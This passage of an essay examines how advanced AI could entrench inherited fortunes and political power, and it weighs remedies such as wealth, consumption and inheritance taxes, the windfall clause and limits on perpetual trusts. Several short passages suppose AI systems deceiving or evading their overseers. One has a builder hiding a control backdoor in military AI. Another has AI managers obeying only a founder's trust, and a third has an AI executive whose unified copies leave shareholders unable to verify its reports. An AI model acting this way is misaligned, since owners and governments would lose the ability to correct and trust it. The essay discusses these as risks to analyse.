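In the best-known study of this question, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002 with surveys of what people at different incomes wanted. A change happened about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent Americans favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. Once Gilens and Page had allowed for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the average citizen's views made almost no difference.

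Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group influences policy. Omar Bashir argued that the statistical method could miss even strong influence by average citizens. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way about 53 per cent of the time.

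Gilens and Page used "affluent" to mean someone richer than 90 per cent of Americans, such as a successful dentist, so their data cannot show what a family with 1 per cent of the country's capital could achieve. The 2026 elections suggest that such a family would have trouble buying a majority on a subject voters cared about, especially if other rich people were funding the other side. There might be fewer rich opponents if wealth became much more concentrated.

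### Services a state needs

A company can also gain influence by providing something the government cannot replace. In 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. By declining, he affected the course of the war without having to win an election or persuade a minister.

Expertise can create the same dependence. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) notes that technology companies often have more resources than the governments that regulate them, partly because they can pay much higher salaries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a company with a temporary lead in AI could secure scarce minerals, chips and the best sites for power stations before others saw their importance. It could also file patents on an enormous scale and help write the regulations.

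Governments have power over these companies too. The US government's June 2026 order made Anthropic withdraw its newest models. If the founder's AI managers ran every delivery to a country's hospitals and army bases, the government could not close her company overnight. But it could seize the company and keep the managers working, unless they refused to obey anyone except her trust.

### Forces that cannot refuse

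Even a dictator needs soldiers to fire, police to make arrests and officials to collect taxes, and any of them may abandon a leader they no longer support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a ruler with a loyal automated army and civil service would need far fewer supporters.

Suppose that a coup needs 1,000 officers to obey, and that each has an independent 99 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that they all obey is

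0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one AI system replace them and all make the same decision, the chance is simply 99 per cent. Real coups can survive some refusals, and officers often wait to see what others do, so the contrast is too sharp. But copies could also refuse together. A model that reliably rejected illegal orders would stop the coup in every unit at once, which is why some proposed safeguards concentrate on what military AI will obey.

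Someone other than the head of state could control an army's AI systems. Someone at the company that builds them could hide a way of controlling them, and a hacker could turn the weapons on their owners. A company at the technological frontier might build a force of its own if robots could make more robots quickly enough. All of this is inference about future systems. A freight company with 10,000 self-driving lorries does not have an army, and the founder's ban on carrying weapons would make it harder for her heirs to acquire one, if the ban survived.

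### Why workers got the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a more general reason to expect automation to weaken democracy. They argue that ruling elites resist democracy because it means accepting policies that ordinary people choose. Industrialisation reduced that resistance. Landowners had feared that voters would divide up their estates, but a car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from public spending, because schools gave them better workers.

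Industrialisation also made it more dangerous to refuse. Workers in cities could organise strikes and gather in crowds, and governments needed ordinary men for mass armies. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* adds that modern states came to depend on taxing the work of vast numbers of people.

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, extends this theory to a world where machines do the work. His reasoning can be put as a comparison. Let *T* be what democratic taxes would cost the owners, and let *q* be the chance that refusing democracy leads to strikes or a revolt that costs them *D*. If they care only about money, they accept democracy when

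*T* < *q* × *D*.

Suppose that in an industrial economy, the taxes voters demand would cost owners 10, and refusing would bring a 30 per cent chance of a revolt that costs them 40. The expected loss from refusing is 12, which is more than the taxes, so the owners give way. After full automation, voters without wages might demand 45. But if automated policing cut the chance of a successful revolt to 5 per cent, the owners' expected loss from refusing would be less than 5, even if a revolt would cost them 95, so they would refuse.

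Garfinkel also points out that dictatorship was the normal form of government for about five thousand years, while democracy has been spreading for only about two hundred. He would bet against democracy if he had to, but he admits that theories about what causes it are very hard to confirm, and that some long trends, such as the rise of states, have never reversed.

The political scientist Carles Boix warns that if AI lets rich countries bring manufacturing home, poorer countries may lose the development and equality that help keep democracies stable, while their governments gain better tools for monitoring and repression. Acemoglu's recent work links democracy's troubles to workers' declining power. *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, a Pitchfork Economics interview about his new book, leaves open whether technology will concentrate power further or help rebuild a more democratic society.

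Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxing workers. Saudi Arabia has remained an absolute monarchy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Institutions that exist before the oil revenue may matter a great deal, although even Norway still needs people to staff its army and ministries.

### The power to disrupt

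Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the end of work. In their view, people can have real power because production needs them or because they can cause enough destruction, and the power to destroy may remain widespread after production no longer needs people. In the comparison above, *D* could stay large even if nobody had a job. One of their examples is a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. This is illegal now, but they regard that as a political fact that a society could change. They hope some less dangerous arrangement could give everyone a say.

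They compare this to exercise. Physical work used to keep people fit, and when it disappeared, people could stay fit by going to the gym instead of returning to the fields. They also think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, since high taxes would no longer discourage hard work and voters tend to see inherited capital income as less deserved than wages.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of society without a coup, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Replying in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, one of the paper's co-authors wrote that human control of the state depends on human officials and soldiers, the possibility of revolt, and formal rules such as elections. The commenter expects the state's dependence on people to fall in all these respects at about the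 same time as labour's share of income.

The commenter also makes two objections to relying on destruction. First, a government that ran mostly on machines would have less to fear from engineered diseases. Ordinary people could threaten one another far more easily than they could threaten a data centre in orbit. Second, if the threat did work, it would give the state a reason to keep fewer people, under closer control. AI could spot dissent before it became organised. The commenter does not rule out effective violence in the near term, but expects that opportunity to disappear.

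The second objection seems stronger, because even a vulnerable government can find a dangerous population inconvenient. Destruction is also less suited than strikes to supporting democracy. A strike becomes more powerful as more people join it, so it favours majorities, but ten people with a virus may be as dangerous as ten million. Their threat could give fanatics a veto without giving the majority any more influence.

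### How rulers could stay

The claim about dynasties depends on their keeping power as well as winning it, and past rulers have eventually lost it. In his Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill describes several ways advanced AI could make power last.

Rulers might live indefinitely, if medicine ends ageing or they become digital minds. They could then want permanent power to enjoy it themselves, even if they didn't care about ideology or descendants.

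Rulers who did die could choose successors who agreed with them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can select, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose the preferences of their biological children too. A government whose citizens all sincerely supported it would not need secret police. Choosing the preferences of the next generation could also make a society's values permanent without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in the same way, parents who designed their children to share their opinions would stop that progress.

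People might even make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could alter his mind so that no evidence would ever weaken his faith, and then live forever.

Outside shocks might also become rarer. New inventions have repeatedly upset old elites, but a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face few such surprises. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. If several powers remained but defence was much easier than attack, each could keep what it had. MacAskill thinks defence might have this advantage in settled star systems, in which case whoever claimed them first could hold them indefinitely.

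Most of these changes would protect a world government much better than a family living under one. A dynasty would also have to survive the period of rapid invention before them, when new rivals would most threaten its fortune.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possibilities are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, which gives a variance of 2,500. If events this century moved the odds to 79 to 21 in one direction or the other, the remaining variance would be

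0.79 × 0.21 × 100² ≈ 1,660,

or about a third less. In this simple case, his estimate means that someone who knew how the century had turned out could predict the long-run future correctly about four times in five, instead of half the time. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

MacAskill's estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation from data, and someone who thought advanced AI unlikely this century would choose a much lower figure. The estimate is also about civilisation as a whole, so it could be correct even if no private fortune lasted beyond 2100.

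### Would the heirs still be in charge?

The founder's descendants might own the company and still lose control of it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge argues against the common expectation that humans will live comfortably as owners of an economy that AI systems run. Millidge considers this outcome possible, and perhaps close to the best realistic one for people.

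A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and that owners of the old kinds do not automatically get a share. Investors could normally solve this by buying a little of everything. But to do that they must be able to buy new assets at a fair price, and AI systems would know far more than people about what those assets were worth. The commenter concludes that the human share of capital would probably fall to roughly zero.

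Suppose that in every decade a third of the economy's value moves to new companies that the heirs cannot buy into at a fair price. After a century, the heirs would keep (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent, of their original share. A family that owned half of the economy's value at the start would own less than 1 per cent of it.

The heirs would have AI systems too, and faithful ones would use their superior knowledge on the heirs' behalf. AI systems cannot own property under present law, so Millidge's conclusion depends on the law changing, or on AI systems controlling property that formally belongs to someone else. Such control would need no new law if the owners could not tell what the AI systems managing their property were doing.

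The shareholders in *What fully automated firms will look like* would have this difficulty with their AI chief executive. Patel predicts that the chief executive's copies would be unified, which could make the difficulty worse. Shareholders today learn about fraud partly from employees who disagree with their bosses, and a company staffed by copies of its chief executive might have nobody who would report it. If the AI executive said that 95 per cent of profits had to go into new computers, the heirs could not easily judge whether this served them or only the executive's own plans. They could hire an AI from a different developer to check, but then they would have to trust that AI.

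The heirs might have little control even if the system was perfectly honest. If it obeyed the founder, her family would be rich, but her instructions would still determine how most of the family's power was used.

### A family, a firm, a state or an AI system

A family is probably the hardest of these to entrench. It depends on laws that others make, and its members can quarrel, overspend or die out. The families that have held political power longest have usually ruled a state rather than just owned property in one. A family might use a private fortune to gain such a position, but it would then have to protect its rule as well as its wealth.

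A firm's power is less personal, because its shares can change hands without interrupting its work. Millions of savers might own the dominant AI company while a few executives, human or artificial, made its decisions. The company would still have to stay ahead of its competitors, unless it controlled the government that regulated the industry.

States already have armies, courts and the power to tax, so they need the least help from AI to dominate everyone else. A small lead could become overwhelming if the growth rate kept rising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of two economies whose size after *t* units of time is e^(*t*²), with one starting a single unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is e^(2*t*+1) times as large, or about 20 times when *t* is 1 and about 150 times when *t* is 2. A state that far ahead could confiscate any fortune within its borders and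 ignore complaints from abroad. Its citizens could still gain from this if they controlled the state.

If AI systems held power, removing a particular owner or minister might change nothing. Clarke and Whittlestone describe how this could happen if a powerful group built its aims into AI systems that later controlled society. The group could then disappear while its aims continued, or the systems could drift towards aims that nobody had chosen. The systems might have no reason to remove the old owners, who could keep their formal position without governing. Japan's imperial family, for example, has kept its throne for well over a thousand years, though other people governed in its name for most of that time.

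## Taxes, spending rules and shared ownership

To stop the founder's family from coming to own half of everything, a government that still answered to voters could tax the family's wealth, spending or inheritances, make the family spend more, or help everyone else own more. Most of these measures target the assumed gap between how fast the family's wealth grows and how fast other people's does. They would be of little use against a family that already controlled the government.

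### A yearly tax on wealth

Trammell and Patel adopt Piketty's main proposal, a heavy tax on capital at rates that rise with the owner's wealth. In the earlier example, a family starts with 1 per cent of all capital, and its wealth grows by 18 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 10.8 per cent. A yearly tax *τ* on the family alone would make the growth rates equal if

1.18 × (1 − *τ*) = 1.108,

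so *τ* would have to be about 6.1 per cent. That is about 36 per cent of the family's yearly income. The family would keep getting richer, but its share would stay at 1 per cent. A 10 per cent tax would halve the share about every 16 years.

These figures leave out what the government does with the money and how the family reacts. If the family stopped spending about 2 per cent of its wealth each year, its share of total wealth would start to grow again, reaching half in about 273 years instead of 73.

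The tax's main drawback is slower growth, because it makes saving less rewarding. In standard models of today's economy, lower saving makes a country poorer but does not slow its growth permanently, since long-run growth comes from labour-saving inventions. After full automation, growth would come from capital. If everyone earns an 18 per cent return on capital and saves 60 per cent of that return, the economy grows by 10.8 per cent a year. If a tax reduced saving to 50 per cent, growth would fall to 9 per cent, and after fifty years the economy would be less than half the size it would otherwise have been. Trammell and Patel would accept slower growth because they see almost no other way to keep ownership widely spread.

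### Whether workers would pay

Albrecht argues that a capital tax would fall on workers for as long as there are workers. He assumes that people save only if they receive a certain return after tax. When the government taxes returns, people save less, and the number of machines falls until each one earns enough to cover the tax and still give savers the return they require. Wages fall because each worker has less equipment.

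The earlier model in which capital replaces labour easily but imperfectly shows the size of the effect. With *a* at 25 per cent, investors stop adding capital when its return before depreciation falls to 33 per cent, and the wage is about 4.13. A yearly tax of 1 per cent on all capital raises the return investors need to 34 per cent. In the long run, the capital stock is 21 per cent smaller and the wage falls by about 0.35, to 3.78. The tax raises only about 0.31 per worker, so workers end up slightly worse off even if they receive all of it.

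An agreement among all countries would not solve this problem, because people can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it. Albrecht adds that the easier it is to replace workers, the more a tax shrinks the capital stock.

Albrecht's conclusion depends on savers refusing to accept a lower return. Owners who love accumulating wealth might keep saving, and the tax would then fall mostly on them. A tax on a few very rich families might also do less harm than a tax on all capital, if other people were willing and able to make the investments those families gave up. In the simplest model of full automation, where machines can do everything workers do, wages no longer depend on the amount of capital, so a capital tax cannot reduce them. His objection is therefore strongest during the transition to full automation, which he expects to be long.

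### Capital that can leave

A country that raises its tax on capital when others do not may drive capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She keeps her existing machines there but puts all her new investment in the other country. At a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. At 20 per cent this takes just over two years, and at 100 per cent about seven months.

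Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital more mobile for other reasons too. When machines wear out or become obsolete quickly, their owners can soon put the replacements elsewhere. Factories that need no skilled workers can operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a common tax. Large countries have put pressure on tax havens before. A 2010 US law threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from the United States unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel have only a faint hope that AI will make such agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

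Norway and Switzerland tax personal wealth every year, at rates of roughly 1 per cent or less. thezvi thinks the major powers could enforce a global wealth tax if they wanted to. He opposes wealth taxes today and expects them to drive away far more people than high income taxes do.

### What voters decided in 2026

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent wealth tax on residents worth more than $1 billion. Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026) gives an early count of 52.8 per cent against and 47.2 per cent in favour. The tax would have covered about 250 people, according to Dolan and Iyer's *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*. The health workers' union that proposed it expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare. A single 5 per cent tax would delay the family in the example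 by about ten months.

Some billionaires left California before the vote on the wealth tax. CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* cites a Stanford University study that estimated their wealth at about $540 billion, or 30 per cent of the state's billionaire wealth. The study concluded that the tax might raise only about $30 billion. Departures alone do not explain this low figure, since a 5 per cent tax on the remaining wealth would raise about $63 billion.

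The proposal would have applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so that people could not escape it by leaving during the campaign. In theory, a surprise tax on existing wealth does not discourage saving, because the saving has already happened. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* why governments seldom rely on such taxes. Owners may see a surprise tax as expropriation, and a government cannot easily convince them that it will never impose another.

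Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the measure, while its supporters raised $33.5 million. The $378 million was less than 0.4 per cent of what the union hoped to collect, so it was a cheap defence if it changed the result. The spending may not have been decisive, because Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the tax. Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires* reports that earlier polls had shown modest support that weakened as the advertisements spread.

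Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42. According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, it bans retroactive taxes and new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. State legislators cannot override the ban, though voters could repeal it. The ban would probably cover both an AI model's weights and shares in the company that owned them.

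Taxes on high incomes did better. Voters in Washington kept a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and voters in Colorado adopted a rate of 8.4 per cent. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on high incomes. But an income tax usually applies to a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells them, so a trust that never sold the freight company could avoid most of the tax.

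Governments have adapted their tax systems to economic change before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives examples such as modern income taxes in the early twentieth century and value-added taxes later in the century, and notes that some of these changes came late. Waiting would be riskier with inherited AI assets, because a family could use the delay to buy political influence.

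### Taxing what people consume

A steady tax on consumption does not discourage saving, because buyers pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Korinek and Lockwood think it should become the main source of revenue once AI has displaced most workers. They expect wage taxes to raise a shrinking share of national income as wages shrink.

They show that a permanent consumption tax at rate *τ* has the same effect as taking

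*τ*/(1 + *τ*)

of all wages and of all the wealth people already own. With a 25 per cent tax, for example, someone with $1 million can buy goods worth $800,000 before tax, just as if the government had taken a fifth of the money at the start. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent to replace all its present taxes.

In Korinek and Lockwood's model without labour, the government can make everyone's consumption almost equal by setting a very high tax rate and sharing out the revenue equally. Real governments would face evasion and administrative costs long before the rate got that high. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would add some tax on capital, even though it discourages saving.

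But a consumption tax would barely slow the family's accumulation, because the family spends only about 2 per cent of its wealth each year. A tax that doubled all prices would halve what that money could buy, but the family's wealth would still grow by 18 per cent a year. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would still end in the complete concentration of capital.

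Whether that matters depends on what is wrong with inequality. thezvi reports Tom Holden's argument that people should care about unequal consumption, which a consumption tax can fix, rather than unequal wealth. thezvi partly agrees, but he worries about political power, so a family that lived modestly and owned most of the country's power stations would trouble him more than it would trouble Holden.

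A government could tax big spenders at a higher rate, but they might postpone their spending until a friendlier government cut the rate, and a perpetual trust could wait for generations.

Many countries already have value-added taxes, which they could extend to AI. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the tokens that people buy for private use but exempt businesses. They oppose general taxes on computers or robots in this period because such taxes would discourage investment.

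### When nobody is consuming

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems absorb a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption. This could happen if the systems pursued goals of their own, or if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest. A consumption tax would then raise very little, and governments would need to tax the capital directly.

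They compare the problem to harvesting. Suppose a country's AI capital grows by 20 per cent a year before tax. If the government takes 4 per cent of it each year, the capital still grows by about 15 per cent a year, and yearly revenue is about 70 times as large after thirty years. If the government takes 20 per cent, it collects five times as much in the first year, but the capital shrinks by 4 per cent a year.

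In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at around 4 per cent a year. With different assumptions about how people value consumption at different times, the best rate is about 11 per cent. These rates are chosen to give people the most benefit over time and do not address the distribution of ownership. A 4 per cent tax would slow the growth of the founder's family's wealth but would not bring it down to the rate at which other people's wealth grows. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the paper.

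### Land and other things nobody can make

A tax on land avoids two of the problems with taxing machines, since owners cannot move land abroad and do not produce less of it when the tax rises. The same applies to mineral deposits and radio frequencies. Many local governments already tax land, though they usually tax the buildings on it too.

However, a tax on natural resources can't raise much money. They account for about 5 per cent of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel, and that income limits how much the tax can collect. If a field earns $1,000 a year in rent, nobody will want to own it once the yearly tax exceeds $1,000. If everyone in the example got 5 per cent of their income from natural resources and the government took all of it, the family would still own half of everything after about 76 years, three years later than before.

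The tax could become much more important in the distant future. If robot factories and solar panels filled the world, space and materials would be scarce, and their owners might receive most of the world's income.

Korinek and Lockwood would apply the same principle to "rents", by which they mean any return above what was needed to get someone to invest. These might include a monopoly's profits or the income from a dataset that nobody else can reproduce. The founder's delivery records might qualify, but her company spent decades and a lot of money collecting them. A heavy tax on the income from them could discourage other companies from collecting similar data.

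### Inheritance taxes and grants to the young

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because they expect such a tax to reduce saving by less than a tax on the living would. People seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own, and many never meant to leave so much. A retired woman who saves enough to live to 100 might die at 85 with $1 million left. She was saving for her own old age, so a tax on what she left would have had little effect on her plans. Trammell and Patel cite research by Kopczuk and Lupton suggesting that about half of the money people leave is left unintentionally, as hers was.

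An inheritance tax has to be much higher than a yearly tax to have the same effect. If the family in the example passed on its fortune every thirty years, an inheritance tax would have to take about 85 per cent of each transfer to match a yearly tax of 6.1 per cent.

A fortune in a perpetual trust may never pass at death, so Britain charges many trusts up to 6 per cent of their value every ten years. A ten-yearly charge would need to be about 47 per cent to stop the family in the example from pulling ahead. If the rich stopped dying, as thezvi expects, a tax at death would raise nothing from them. Even if they did die, he thinks a rate high enough to raise much money would badly distort people's behaviour.

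The government could use the revenue to give every child some capital, which Trammell and Patel call a "baby bonus". The United States has a small version that puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At the 18 per cent return in the example, $1,000 left untouched for thirty years would grow to about $143,000. Average wealth outside the family would meanwhile grow only about 22-fold, so a child who did not need the money sooner would catch up a little.

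But someone without wages might have to live on the grant and could spend it all. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that, without other redistribution, a maximum spending rate might be necessary to keep people from using up the assets they and their children depend on. They also point out that if governments permanently limited the gap between rich and poor, the families with the most children could eventually hold the largest share of wealth.

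### Making the rich spend

The 5 per cent minimum payout for American foundations would hardly restrain one that earned 20 per cent a year. If it paid out 5 per cent of its assets at the end of each year, it would still grow by 14 per cent. It would have to pay out about 7.7 per cent to grow no faster than ordinary savers, at 10.8 per cent. Trammell and Patel also think foundations can largely get round the rule, for example by giving to a donor-advised fund, a kind of charitable account that has no payout requirement.

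They suggest applying a similar rule to rich individuals. Someone who did not spend enough would lose the difference to the government, so the rule would amount to a 100 per cent tax on saving above a limit. They admit the rule is crude, but think it might be easier to pass because it need not be called a tax. It would target the family's high saving rate, which is its biggest advantage.

The rule would need to define spending, because a rich person could pay for research and keep the patents, which would really be an investment. thezvi thinks the rule would cause enormous waste, as owners of huge fortunes used up resources just to comply.

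Spending can also buy power. A family that had to get rid of 7.7 per cent of its wealth every year might put much of that money into election campaigns, newspapers and think tanks. The family would then accumulate wealth more slowly but would be buying political influence, unless the government didn't count such spending towards the requirement.

### Helping other people to own more

Governments could instead try to raise the returns of small investors. Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest customers' savings in riskier, more profitable assets. Taxpayers might have to cover any losses, because governments insure bank deposits. A government could also make it cheaper for companies to list their shares, or tax private companies more heavily. Equal returns alone would not be enough, because the family in the example would still save much more than other people.

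A public wealth fund can save on behalf of people who do not. The government buys shares and either reinvests the income or distributes it to citizens. Norway saves much of its oil revenue this way, and Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly dividend. Korinek and Lockwood favor such funds partly because they act as insurance. The shares should pay well if AI replaces most workers, just as revenue from taxes on wages falls. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares earn modest returns, but people still have their wages.

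Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a fund of this kind in 2021. Large American companies would pay it 2.5 per cent of their value each year in shares, and every adult citizen would receive a part. Paying in shares helps owners who have valuable holdings but little cash. But thezvi doubts that this option would make a wealth tax work in California, because he thinks people would still leave the state.

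A fund that earned 18 per cent, like other investors in the example, could keep up with the founder's family only by paying out nothing. Voters would probably want some of the money sooner. A large fund would also give the government votes in most of the country's companies, which could help a ruling party entrench itself.

Korinek and Lockwood also discuss Universal Basic Capital, which would give people their own shares in AI companies. That would keep the shareholder votes away from the government, but people who needed money could sell their shares to the rich.

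### A promise to give away a windfall

A company could also promise in advance to share its profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI developers sign a binding agreement to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The amount depends on the size of the company's profits relative to world economic output.

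| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Fraction the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10 per cent of its profits. If the founder's family had its whole fortune in this company, its return would fall from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent, the same as everyone else's.

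The promise is cheap when a company makes it, because large profits of this kind are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning such profits by 2060. They estimate the promise's expected cost at about $650 million in present value, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

American directors have a legal duty to act in their company's interests, but O'Keefe and colleagues think courts would accept the promise because courts judge a decision by its expected cost at the time. For example, the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 were a reasonable payment when granted, although they later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

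O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might well be better for governments to tax these profits, but argue that a few companies are easier to persuade than a political majority. The money could also go to people in countries that have no power to tax the companies.

They worry that companies would find ways round the agreement. A company could split up, for example. Twenty companies with profits of $250 billion each would owe nothing under these brackets, although together they would earn the same $5 trillion. The founder's trust, with its two hundred separate companies, could easily stay under the threshold unless the agreement combined the profits of companies with the same owner.

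A company may also drop a profit-sharing rule before the profits arrive. OpenAI used to cap its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed this cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received a large shareholding instead. A binding contract with outsiders would be harder to abandon than a rule a company sets for itself.

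### Shares in the company that builds AGI

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Pension funds, charities and foreign governments could buy them too, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The home government would still regulate the companies, but would promise not to nationalise them or impose confiscatory taxes.

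He calls this "basically the status quo", since investors around the world already own shares in many AI companies. He says he is not highly convinced that it is the best plan. Its main attraction is that it relies on existing property law and gives powerful people in many countries a reason to defend it.

Bostrom also argues that it would be more equal than nationalisation. He estimates that the Gini coefficient for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. If the US government owned the only AGI company and every American had an equal stake, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. However, the comparison covers only the starting point. Some shareholders would save more than others, and their stakes could become more unequal over time, as fortunes do in the family example.

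Owning shares may also bring little control. In one version of Bostrom's plan, ordinary shares have one vote each, while the founders' shares could have 1,000. If the founders kept 1 per cent of the shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but a founder who wanted to keep control for her heirs would have a strong reason to refuse.

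The promise to investors could also hinder the other remedies, because it would protect the founder's trust as well as a teacher's pension. Bostrom expects governments to go on taxing dividends and capital gains, so the promise need not rule out every tax on shareholders. But large investors would probably regard a yearly tax of 6.1 per cent on their wealth as the kind of confiscation the government had promised to avoid.

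## Limits on duration, copying and control

A tax could limit the founder's family to 1 per cent of the country's wealth, but her AI managers could still run the freight company for centuries under instructions that nobody alive had chosen. Other proposals leave the family's wealth untouched but limit how long such an arrangement can last, how many copies of an AI one owner can run, or whose orders the copies obey.

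### Bringing back the rule against perpetuities

Catanzaro calls for an urgent rethink of the reforms that weakened the rule against perpetuities and other limits on dead-hand control. Under the strict old rule, the founder's trust could last about 111 years. When it ended, her shares would belong outright to her living descendants, who could sell the company, carry weapons or switch off the managers.

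Restoring the rule would therefore make long-term control depend on the consent of the living, but it would not break up the fortune. The descendants could put the shares into a new trust for another century, much as English families renewed their strict settlements. The founder could also leave her shares to a charitable trust, which may last forever even where the rule survives. Or she could set up the family's trust in a state that had not restored the rule.

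Courts in some states may be able to strike down perpetual trusts without new legislation. According to *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, nine state constitutions forbid "perpetuities", but five of those states have statutes that allow perpetual trusts. The article argues that the bans were aimed at entails. A perpetual trust keeps property in a family much as an entail did, so a court that accepted this history could hold such a trust unconstitutional. The article also considers whether courts in these states may give effect to a perpetual trust from another state. If they may not, the founder would find it harder to avoid the ban by setting up the trust in South Dakota.

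Longer lives would weaken the rule against perpetuities, because its 21 years start only after the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. *Dead Hand Control* (Hirsch 2025) mentions an old science fiction theme in which the very rich live on indefinitely while everyone else dies. If medicine allowed one person alive at the founder's death to live another 500 years, the founder's trust could last 521 years. A fixed limit in years would avoid this problem.

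Legislators could also make the founder's instructions easier to change. Courts can already change a charitable trust whose purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impractical or wasteful, though they must stay close to the donor's charitable aims. A similar rule for every family trust would let a judge lift the ban on selling the company once keeping it had become wasteful, regardless of her trained model's output about what she had meant. Cronan thinks the old ways of limiting entails can inform the law of perpetual trusts. For example, a modern common recovery might let an adult beneficiary use a simple court procedure to take a share of the property free of the trust.

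Such reforms are closer to the precise remedies that Shepard prefers to the old rule. But they work only if somebody goes to court, so legislators would also have to ban silent trusts, whose beneficiaries may not know they have anything to challenge.

### When a fixed end date helps

The founder might reply that her descendants, or a board, should decide when the arrangement is no longer useful. Jaag (2026), in *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment*, models this choice for charitable foundations. In the model, if a board shares the founder's aims and a fixed lifespan wouldn't change how anyone else behaves, letting the board decide when to close the foundation is at least as good as setting its lifespan in advance.

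An end date can help when board members gain from keeping the foundation open, through salaries, control or prestige. Suppose the foundation's work is worth 10 in the first year and 1 less each year after that, so it becomes harmful in the twelfth year. If staying open is worth 3 a year to the board, the board will keep the foundation open until the end of the fourteenth year. A trust company that collects fees from the founder's family has the same reason to keep her trust going.

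A promise of permanence can also help, because people may work harder for an organisation they expect to survive. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that conditions turn bad and running the foundation costs 60 more than it directly achieves. An early manager who is sure the foundation will survive makes an effort that adds 50 and costs 12.5. One who expects the board to close it in bad conditions makes an effort that adds 40 and costs 8, and the 40 is lost if it closes. Leaving out the direct value of good conditions, which is the same either way, permanence gives

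50 − 12.5 − 0.2 × 60 = 25.5,

while freedom to close gives

0.8 × 40 − 8 = 24.

Permanence is slightly better in Jaag's theoretical model, even though the board would be right to close the foundation once conditions had turned bad. The numbers are invented, and Jaag does not test the model on real foundations. The reasoning suggests that automation weakens the case for permanence, since well-built AI managers would not need job security to work hard.

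### Laws that lapse

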